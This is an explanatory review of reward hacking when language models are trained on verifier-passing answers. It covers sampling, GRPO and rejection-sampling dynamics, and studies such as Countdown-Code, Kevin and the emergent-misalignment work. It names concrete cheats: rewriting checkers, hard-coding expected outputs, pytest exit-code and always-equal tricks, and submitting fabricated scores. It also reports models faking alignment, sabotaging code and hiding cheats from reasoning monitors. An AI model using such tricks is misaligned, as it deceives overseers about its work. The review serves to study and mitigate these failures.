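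Removing duplicates can also change the mix of passing answers within a single prompt. On an easy prompt, 1,000 samples contain about 200 genuine answers, 20 accidental false passes and 1 gamed answer. If the genuine answers include only five distinct programs and the accidental passes only two, keeping one copy of each leaves eight programs, and the gamed answer's share rises from about 0.5 percent to 12.5 percent. On a very hard prompt, removing duplicates helps any genuine answer that turns up, because it then counts as much as a trick that appeared many times.

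### Tricks that carry over

Training on one prompt also changes what the model does on others, because every prompt adjusts the same weights. Chatterjee (2020), in *Coherent Gradients*, argued that training favours changes that help many examples at once. Each training step averages the small adjustments computed from individual examples, so an adjustment that several examples share changes the model more than one that suits only a single example.

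In a small worked case from Chatterjee and Zielinski's *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022), four training examples each have one feature of their own and one that all four share, and either feature is enough to predict the answer. When the adjustments from the four examples are averaged, the shared feature gets four times as much weight as any other feature, so the model mostly learns the shared one. It then also gets a fifth example right, because that example has the shared feature.

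A way of gaming tests can be a shared feature of this kind. Returning the expected output whenever the input matches a visible test works for a sorting task, a date parser and a tax calculator, while the algorithm in a genuine solution may fit only one of them. If the five or six gamed answers in the one-answer-per-prompt training set above all use this trick, training pushes the model towards it five or six times as strongly as towards an algorithm that appears once.

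Genuine answers also have things in common, such as careful reading of the specification or handling of empty inputs, and about 80 genuine answers in that training set support those habits. The habits are usually enough to pass a new easy task, but they don't produce a pass on a new task that the model can't solve, where the trick still might.

In *From Language to Programs*, Guu, Pasupat and colleagues (2017) expected learning to carry over between examples in a way that favored correct programs. They trained a model to turn instructions such as "the man in the yellow hat moves" into small programs, and they checked only whether each program produced the right final scene. An average of at least 1,600 programs passed for each example, and nearly all of them were misreadings that happened to produce that scene. The researchers reasoned that the correct programs would all translate "yellow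 hat" in the same way, while the misreadings would follow no pattern and might cancel out.

Both arguments use the same mechanism but differ on which kind of answer is more consistent. Accidental false passes often resemble Guu and colleagues' misreadings, since each has its own bug, but answers that game the verifier can be as consistent as a correct translation.

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained small Qwen3 models with reinforcement learning on LeetCode programming problems, showing some of the tests in the prompt. At first, ordinary wrong programs that passed only those tests were fairly common and obvious hard-coding was much rarer, but hard-coding eventually dominated. One such program, meant to count the ways of colouring a grid, stored the answers for three grid sizes and returned 0 for all others.

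Their simulator, also called SimHack, tracks each prompt's chances of a correct answer, a gamed answer and any other answer. It includes carry-over, so a gamed pass on one prompt can raise the chance of gaming on the rest. They fitted it to ten training runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then predicted when gaming would reach half of all answers in runs of a 4-billion-parameter model on the same problems. The median prediction was off by 11.3 percent. This accuracy suggests that treating each prompt separately would miss something important, though it doesn't prove that shared adjustments are the cause.

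### The next round starts from a changed prior

After training, the team samples again from the new model. Singh and colleagues found that three rounds of sampling and training on MATH brought a model to 41.9 percent accuracy, compared with 40.3 percent for a single round with three times as many solutions per problem.

Suppose that one round of training doubles the rates of genuine answers and accidental false passes on the easy prompts. In one case, the trick also spreads, and gaming rises from 0.1 to 1 percent of attempts on every prompt. In the other, skill spreads, and genuine answers on the very hard prompts rise from 0.001 to 1 percent while gaming stays where it was. The next training set then contains these shares of gamed answers (the rates are invented):

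| Answers kept per prompt | First round | Second round, trick spreads | Second round, skill spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pass | 0.5% | 2.5% | 0.3% |
| One | 5.7% | 11.5% | 1.1% |

The same procedure and the same tests can therefore clean up the data or make it worse. STaR and ReST-EM retrain the original model each round, which limits the build-up of changes in the model itself. But the latest model writes the new training data, so a trick it has learned can still reach the next round.

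STaR has some protection because it keeps only the model's most likely reasoning for each problem, so a trick that appears once in a thousand attempts will almost never enter the training data. But if a trick becomes the most likely answer to a prompt, STaR selects it every time.

### Reinforcement learning on the same signal

Reinforcement learning can use the same verifier and the same passing answers, but it updates the model after each small batch and then samples from the updated model. The distinction is not sharp, since Zelikman and colleagues describe STaR as an approximation to a standard reinforcement-learning method. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) shows that the methods differ mainly in what they maximise. REINFORCE, the simplest form of reinforcement learning, raises the average pass probability Z. Rejection sampling raises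 the average logarithm of Z, and the widely used GRPO method comes close to raising the average arcsine of the square root of Z.

This determines how much each prompt counts. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the weight for each prompt. Applying these weights to the 90 easy and 10 very hard prompts shows how much of the initial push towards passing answers goes to gamed ones.

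| Method | Weight on a prompt with pass probability Z | Share of the push towards gamed answers |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 1 | 0.5% |
| GRPO | 1/√(Z(1 − Z)) | 1.0% |
| Rejection sampling with no limit on samples | 1/Z | 7.0% |

The REINFORCE figure matches a training set that keeps every passing answer. If the set keeps only one passing answer per prompt, the result approaches the last row as the number of samples grows. The GRPO figure assumes that Z is known exactly. With 16 samples per prompt, a very hard prompt would produce at least one passing answer only about 2 percent of the time, so it would influence training in rare, large jumps.

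The table covers only the start of training. Once the model passes the easy prompts almost every time, those prompts change it little, and a larger share of the training update comes from prompts where most passes are false. Reinforcement learning that starts with a low share of gaming can therefore end with a high one.

Frequent updates also change the odds on a single prompt. Guu and colleagues call this the rich getting richer, because an answer that is already likely turns up more often and gains more from each update. Suppose the model gives a gamed answer 10 percent of the time, a genuine one 5 percent and a failing one 85 percent, and training adjusts a separate score for each. Under REINFORCE, by the time 99 percent of attempts pass, the odds of a gamed answer over a genuine one have risen from 2 to 1 to more than 20 to 1. Fitting the model to one fixed sample would leave the odds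 at 2 to 1. A genuine answer that started ahead would gain the same advantage, so frequent updates favour genuine answers on easy prompts and gaming on very hard ones.

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva found that a model that gamed more often before training sometimes took longer to reach the point where half its answers were gamed. Drawing more samples per prompt could make a model reach that point sooner, probably because it found the rare trick sooner. Putting easy problems first also made this happen sooner than many other orders did. They suggest that the hard problems then come together at the end, where few correct answers compete with the trick. Four better orderings that they chose with the simulator delayed the takeover in real training runs by an average of 96.6 percent compared with four standard ones.

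Davis and Recht point out that if a model could fit every prompt perfectly, the choice between these objectives would not matter, because each is highest when every answer passes. With an imperfect verifier, a model that solves every task and a model that games every task both reach that maximum. Which model training produces depends on the starting prior, the order and weight of the prompts, and what carries over from one prompt to another. Cheating can also carry over to tasks outside training. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found that models that had learned to cheat in training also cheated on HumanEval and LeetCode problems.

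## What have models learned from passing answers that were wrong?

A small share of gamed answers in fine-tuning data can have almost no effect at first, then lead the model to game nearly every problem once reinforcement learning begins. Researchers have seen this both when they planted the wrong answers and when they let some in by accident. The size of the effect varies greatly between models, partly because some can solve far more of their training problems without gaming.

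### An early experiment

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained an assistant on a series of tasks designed to reward bad behaviour, using expert iteration as one of their training methods. The early tasks rewarded it for agreeing with a user's political views, and a later one for altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. They then put the assistant in a setting it had not trained on, where it could edit the code that calculated its reward.

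The assistant tampered less than 1 percent of the time, while a model trained only to be helpful never did. Retraining the assistant to behave well on the early tasks reduced the tampering but did not end it. Because the tasks rewarded misbehaviour throughout, the experiment shows that gaming can carry over to a new setting, but not how few wrong answers are enough to cause it.

### A 1.2 percent leak

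*Countdown-Code* measures that more directly, using a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, the player can make 13 from 3, 5 and 2 with 3 × 5 − 2. The model receives a file with a blank for the expression and another that tests the answer, and it can edit both. The researchers also checked each answer against the original puzzle, but never used that check as a reward.

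The researchers had OpenAI's o4-mini write about 16,000 solutions and kept the 15,599 that passed the tests, as a team that filters on passes alone would. About 190 of these, or 1.2 percent, passed by cheating. Nobody had asked o4-mini to cheat, but it sometimes did when it could not solve a problem. The researchers fine-tuned smaller open-weight models on the filtered set, then trained them on 4,000 new puzzles using reinforcement learning with GRPO, rewarding any solution that passed.

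Without the fine-tuning, only two of eight models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. With it, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which had not learned to cheat before, peaked at cheating rates of 80 to 90 percent. In a final test at temperature zero, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated on 96 percent of puzzles. Llama 3.1 8B never learned to cheat, and Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20 percent.

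To test whether fine-tuning alone had caused the change, regardless of the data, the researchers removed every cheating example, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the rest and repeated the same reinforcement learning. Cheating stayed near zero, and the model solved about 78 percent of the puzzles honestly.

The models began reinforcement learning with cheating rates near zero, after fine-tuning on data that was 98.8 percent honest. But overriding the test works on every puzzle, including those the model can't solve, so it is the kind of trick that training reinforces most. In some models, honest solving got worse as cheating became dominant.

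The data also influenced which trick the models used. Almost every cheat by the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct replaced the checking function with one that always passes. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone, changed the target number to one it could reach.

In a second experiment, the researchers fixed the fine-tuning set at 2,000 examples and made 5, 10 or 20 percent of them cheats. A larger share made cheating start earlier, but Llama 3.2 3B eventually cheated about 80 percent of the time at every share. For this model, 100 cheats among 2,000 examples did far more harm than about 190 among 15,599, so the proportion mattered more than the count. Keeping every pass instead of one per prompt changes that proportion, so the choice matters more than it might seem.

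Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct levelled off at about 19 percent when 5 percent of its fine-tuning examples contained cheating, compared with about 60 percent without fine-tuning. The honest examples may have protected it, but the experiment had no arm with 2,000 purely honest examples to confirm this.

When the models carried their cheating over to HumanEval, they could no longer rewrite the checker, so they copied expected outputs into their code. The table shows the share of passing solutions that a language-model judge classified as cheating.

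| Model | Before training | After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 4% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3% | 38% |

Qwen3-8B's rate rose from 3 percent after fine-tuning to 17 percent after reinforcement learning. The exact rates are uncertain because the judge agreed only moderately to substantially with human reviewers, but the increases are large.

Of these experiments, the fine-tuning stage most closely resembles rejection-sampling fine-tuning at scale, and on its own it caused little cheating. The comparison is imperfect because a stronger model wrote the training data. On hard tasks, much more than 1.2 percent of a model's own passing answers could be gamed.

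### Training on honest answers only

Removing every gamed answer does not always prevent gaming. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), Ariana Azarbal and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini short coding problems, each with one incorrect test. A system prompt told the model to pass the tests even if that meant special-casing its solution, which it did 28 percent of the time.

The researchers drew ten answers per problem, chose honest ones, and used a language-model judge to remove any that still contained special-casing. Azarbal then read much of the set and removed two or three cases the judge had missed. This left 146 examples, all with honest final code. The researchers fine-tuned the model on these examples without the system prompt that had encouraged cheating.

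After training, the model special-cased its code more often on new problems from the same collection. As a control, the researchers fine-tuned it on the same answers with the original prompt left in, and the rate of special-casing fell.

The filter checked only the final code, but each example also contained the model's reasoning. Half of the reasoning texts mentioned the tests, 32 percent stated an intention to pass them, and 20 percent noted that one was wrong. Without the original prompt, the training data showed a model focused on passing tests without being told to. GPT-4o also cheated more after training on these answers. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated often, cheated less, but the version without the original prompt led to more cheating than the control for every model.

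STaR creates a similar mismatch when it leaves its hints out of the training data. A team could also create one by accident if it collected data from an agent told to keep going until the tests pass, then left that instruction out of the training examples. Nobody has tested whether omitting such an ordinary instruction has the same effect.

Azarbal and colleagues say their mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models game tests today. They found the mechanism in one kind of coding problem and a multiple-choice version of that problem. They also did not train on the final code without the reasoning, which would have shown whether the reasoning was responsible.

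### Two models from one base

Experiments on small models don't show whether commercial-scale reinforcement learning has the same effect. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compared DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which started from the same pretrained base model. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly with supervised fine-tuning, and trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

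Both worked as agents on multi-step jobs such as cleaning data or searching logs. Tampering with the scoring code, inventing an intermediate result, or reading an answer file left in the folder counted as an exploit, even if the final answer was right. In one run, R1-Zero read its checking script and found that the script never opened the trained model. It then submitted plausible scores with an empty model file.

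| | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits, standard tasks | 0.6% | 13.9% |
| Exploits, harder versions of the tasks | 3.9% | 22.3% |
| Tasks completed correctly | 77.8% | 81.2% |

The comparison uses two finished models rather than one model before and after training, and DeepSeek's training procedures for them differed in more than the use of reinforcement learning. Thaman's description also implies only about 275 scored runs per model, so V3's rate amounts to one or two runs with exploits and R1-Zero's to about 38. V3's rates of 0.4 to 0.8 percent in each of the four task families are hard to reconcile with that sample size, since a single exploit would put a family's rate above 1 percent.

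The overall gap is too large to be due to chance. Thaman found the same pattern within the OpenAI, Google and Anthropic line-ups, where models that relied most on reinforcement learning exploited more often. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, whose training also included some reinforcement learning, had no exploits on the standard tasks, so reinforcement learning doesn't always lead to exploits.

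### When honest answers are out of reach

All 13 models in Thaman's benchmark cheated on the harder tasks at least as often as on the standard ones. The harder versions offered the same opportunities to cheat, but the median honest solution took 23 steps instead of 12. If a model trains on such tasks, cheating may produce most of its rewarded answers from the start.

In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write kernels, the routines that run on graphics processors. They gave it a working version of each routine in PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, and rewarded it for a correct and fast version in the lower-level language CUDA. The distilled 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model they began with often gamed the check by copying the PyTorch version into its answer, inheriting from it, or falling back to it when the new code crashed, and it failed to learn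 the task.

Their explanation is that gamed kernels were probably the only ones earning any reward, and GRPO magnifies rare successes. It scores each answer by how many standard deviations its reward lies above the average for that prompt. Suppose a model writes 16 answers, and each earns a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if not. If only one passes, its score is (1 − 0.0625)/0.242, or about 3.9. If eight pass, each of them scores (1 − 0.5)/0.5, or 1. GRPO therefore reinforces a lone gamed pass on a hard prompt nearly four times as strongly as each pass on a prompt the model solves half the time.

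The researchers switched to QwQ-32B, a stronger model. Given 16 tries of eight rounds each, the final system produced a correct kernel on 82 percent of test tasks, up from 56 percent before training. The model still gamed tasks that rewarded merging several operations, by merging the trivial ones and leaving the compute-heavy one in PyTorch. The researchers then gave zero reward to any answer containing PyTorch's own operations. They report no gaming rates and changed both the model and the checks, so their results support starting with a stronger model but don't show how much it helped. The results are consistent with Zhao and colleagues' finding that weaker models leave larger held-out gaps.

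A starting model can also be too weak to learn much. In *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to raise the share of kernels GPT-5 got right on a single attempt from 43.7 to 77.0 percent. When they tried Qwen models with 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters, the reward soon stopped rising. They suggest this happened because the models could write working kernels for only a few problems. Their environment also used code analysis and a language-model judge to block gaming, so models that couldn't write working kernels had few other ways to earn reward.

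In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) used separate evaluators for reward and measurement. They trained four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters for 500 steps on 1,461 hard programming-contest problems. The reward came from a leaky evaluator that ran each submission inside the testing tool pytest. A submission could fool it by ending the program with a success code, returning an object that compares as equal to anything, or adding a file that changes how pytest reports failures. A strict evaluator, which never influenced training, ran the solution on its own and compared its outputs as text.

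In one version, the system prompt described the three tricks. The leaky pass rate rose in all four models while the strict rate stayed near zero, so the models got better at passing the tests but barely improved at programming. In another version, the prompt didn't mention gaming, but the models had first trained on synthetic documents about the testing environment. All four models again came to use the tricks.

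The Qwen models also passed the strict evaluator some of the time, mainly by hard-coding answers to the test inputs, which were the same for both evaluators. An audit that blocks known tricks but reuses the same inputs can therefore still count gamed answers as correct.

These trained habits also spread to models that had not had the training. When Claude Opus 4.7 was given three passing submissions from one of the trained models as references, 51.5 percent of its own submissions were confirmed cheats. With ten references, 84.9 percent were. GPT-5.5 stayed below 1 percent. If a team collected those submissions as passing answers, the next model's training data would contain tricks that its own generator might never have tried.

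### Wider misbehaviour

Learning to game tests may lead a model to misbehave in other ways. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that learned about ways to cheat from synthetic documents or its prompt, then trained on real coding environments that Anthropic uses for its products. The model learned to cheat, and in other tests it cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals, faked agreement with its developers' aims and tried to sabotage code, including the code for the study itself.

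Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made the model behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Three remedies worked: stopping the cheating, using more varied safety training, and telling the model during training that the cheating was acceptable. The last one prevented the wider misbehaviour even though the model still learned to cheat.

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) tried to reproduce this at the UK's AI Security Institute with four open models, two Olmo 3 models and two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models. Their control was a model that went through the same reinforcement learning with the loopholes closed.

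When the prompt described the cheats and asked the models not to use them, all four models learned to cheat in most runs. When the models learned about the cheats only from about 70,000 synthetic documents, both Olmo models learned to cheat, but neither GPT-OSS model did. Misbehaviour beyond cheating was much less consistent. Among the Olmo models trained on the documents, the average misalignment score across six tests ranged from 5.7 to 12.8 percent.

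The highest-scoring Olmo 7B run got 10.8 of its 12.8 points from one test, in which it framed a colleague 65 percent of the time. Olmo 7B's increase over the control was also less clear than Olmo 32B's, because the control had drifted towards misbehaviour as well. Training on documents about cheating raised the score for Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS-120B even before any reinforcement learning, which did not happen in Anthropic's study. Some of the misbehaviour that seems to result from rewarding cheating may therefore come from the documents.

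The open models learned to cheat reliably, but whether cheating leads to wider misbehavior seems to depend on details that differ between their training and Anthropic's. In both studies, and in Hu and colleagues' work, the researchers chose the loopholes and made sure the models knew about them, so the rates are a poor guide to how often a model would find a loophole on its own.

### Remedies during training

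*Countdown-Code* compares several remedies on one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, after fine-tuning it on the contaminated data. All of them held the cheating rate below 20 percent, but most made the model somewhat worse at solving the puzzles.

| Remedy | Puzzles solved honestly |
|---|---|
| Remove cheats from the fine-tuning data | About 78% |
| Reduce the reward for a cheating pass | Recovers and keeps improving |
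| Mild prompt against changing the tests | About 40% |
| Strict prompt against changing the tests | Falls to zero |
| Prompt that asks for cheating, removed after training | Falls early, then partly recovers |

The filter in the first row needs an exact check of every example, but only once, before training starts. The reduced reward needs a cheat detector that runs on every attempt. In this game the model can cheat only by editing a file, so comparing the files before and after each attempt is enough. That comparison would not catch a program that hard-codes its outputs.

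Under the reduced reward, an honest pass earns 1, a cheating pass earns 1 minus the penalty p, and a failure earns 0. With p at 0.25, cheating earns more on average on any puzzle the model solves honestly less than 75 percent of the time. With p at 0.75, that threshold drops to 25 percent. This may be why larger penalties worked better in the experiment. They also had a larger effect on other problems, and the rate of cheating among passing solutions fell from 38 to 15 percent on HumanEval. But with any penalty below 1, cheating still earns the most on a puzzle the model can't solve.

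Hu and colleagues tested prompts that ranged from requesting the tricks to prohibiting them. Prohibitions delayed and reduced cheating but did not prevent it. When the prompt was against cheating, the models often hid or disguised it in their reasoning. When asked directly, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B still recognised the tricks as cheating, but it described its own use of them as a way to prevent cheating.

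Inoculation prompting names the cheat in the training prompt and allows it. A model that then cheats is following instructions, so training should be less likely to make it dishonest in general. Anthropic's results support this for wider misbehaviour, and in *Countdown-Code* the method nearly eliminated cheating once the instruction was removed. In Golechha and colleagues' runs, however, a reader noticed that the prompt asking for cheating produced the highest average misalignment. The researchers agreed that low rates and wide error bars made it hard to conclude much either way.

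In the perfect-labels experiment, Azarbal and colleagues collected answers under a prompt that encouraged cheating and trained on them under one that didn't. Cheating rose, which suggests that the pairing of prompt and answer matters. Azarbal has since described a remedy that reverses this, collecting answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour and training on them under a more tolerant one.

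Improving the verifier addresses the cause more directly. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a model to explain decisions by citing the features behind them, with either an exact or a deliberately weakened verifier. With the exact verifier, the average score on unseen cases rose from 0.73 to 0.87 over 150 steps, though in only two runs. One weakened verifier checked only that the cited features were enough to determine the decision, and the model learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight features when three were enough. Rewarding only the final outcome gave no learning signal in 137 of the 150 steps, and the score ended at 0.71. One of the four types of verifier flaw tested was harmless.

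A team can't detect cheating from its training records alone. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) considers a monitor that can see every prompt, answer, verdict, probability and update from a training run. Suppose two different answers to a prompt both pass, but only one is correct. The verifier treats them alike, so the training record would be the same if the other answer were the correct one. The paper concludes that detecting cheating requires a source of information about correctness besides the verifier, such as a hidden test or a person who reads a sample.

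### Penalising the written reasoning

The reasoning that models often write out before answering can reveal a plan to cheat. In Thaman's benchmark, 72 percent of the exploits by models with visible reasoning came with an explicit rationale. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give evidence from Google against penalising such plans as a way to discourage cheating.

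Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which Google accidentally let a penalty for shortcuts apply to the model's reasoning. During training, language about cheating became 61 percent less frequent, while features of the solutions that Google associates with cheating became 26 percent more frequent. The share of cheats that the reasoning never mentioned rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, talk of cheating stayed roughly constant.

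If the 26 percent rise reflects the number of cheats, then for every 100 cheats at the start there were 126 at the end. Silent cheats rose from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones fell only from about 89 to 80. Most of the fall in cheating-related language must then come from something else, such as fewer mentions per answer or fewer mentions in honest answers. A team that watched only the reasoning would have seen this language fall by 61 percent while cheating probably became more common.

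A model's reasoning may not reveal a cheat even when training does not penalise the reasoning. Hu and colleagues applied no such penalty, yet the reasoning hid or disguised the trick in about 30 percent of confirmed cheats by the two Qwen models and in nearly all of those by Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Golechha and colleagues saw Olmo 32B work through an honest solution in its reasoning and then submit a cheat. This happened more often when they penalised the model for moving far from its starting behaviour, a common way to keep training stable.
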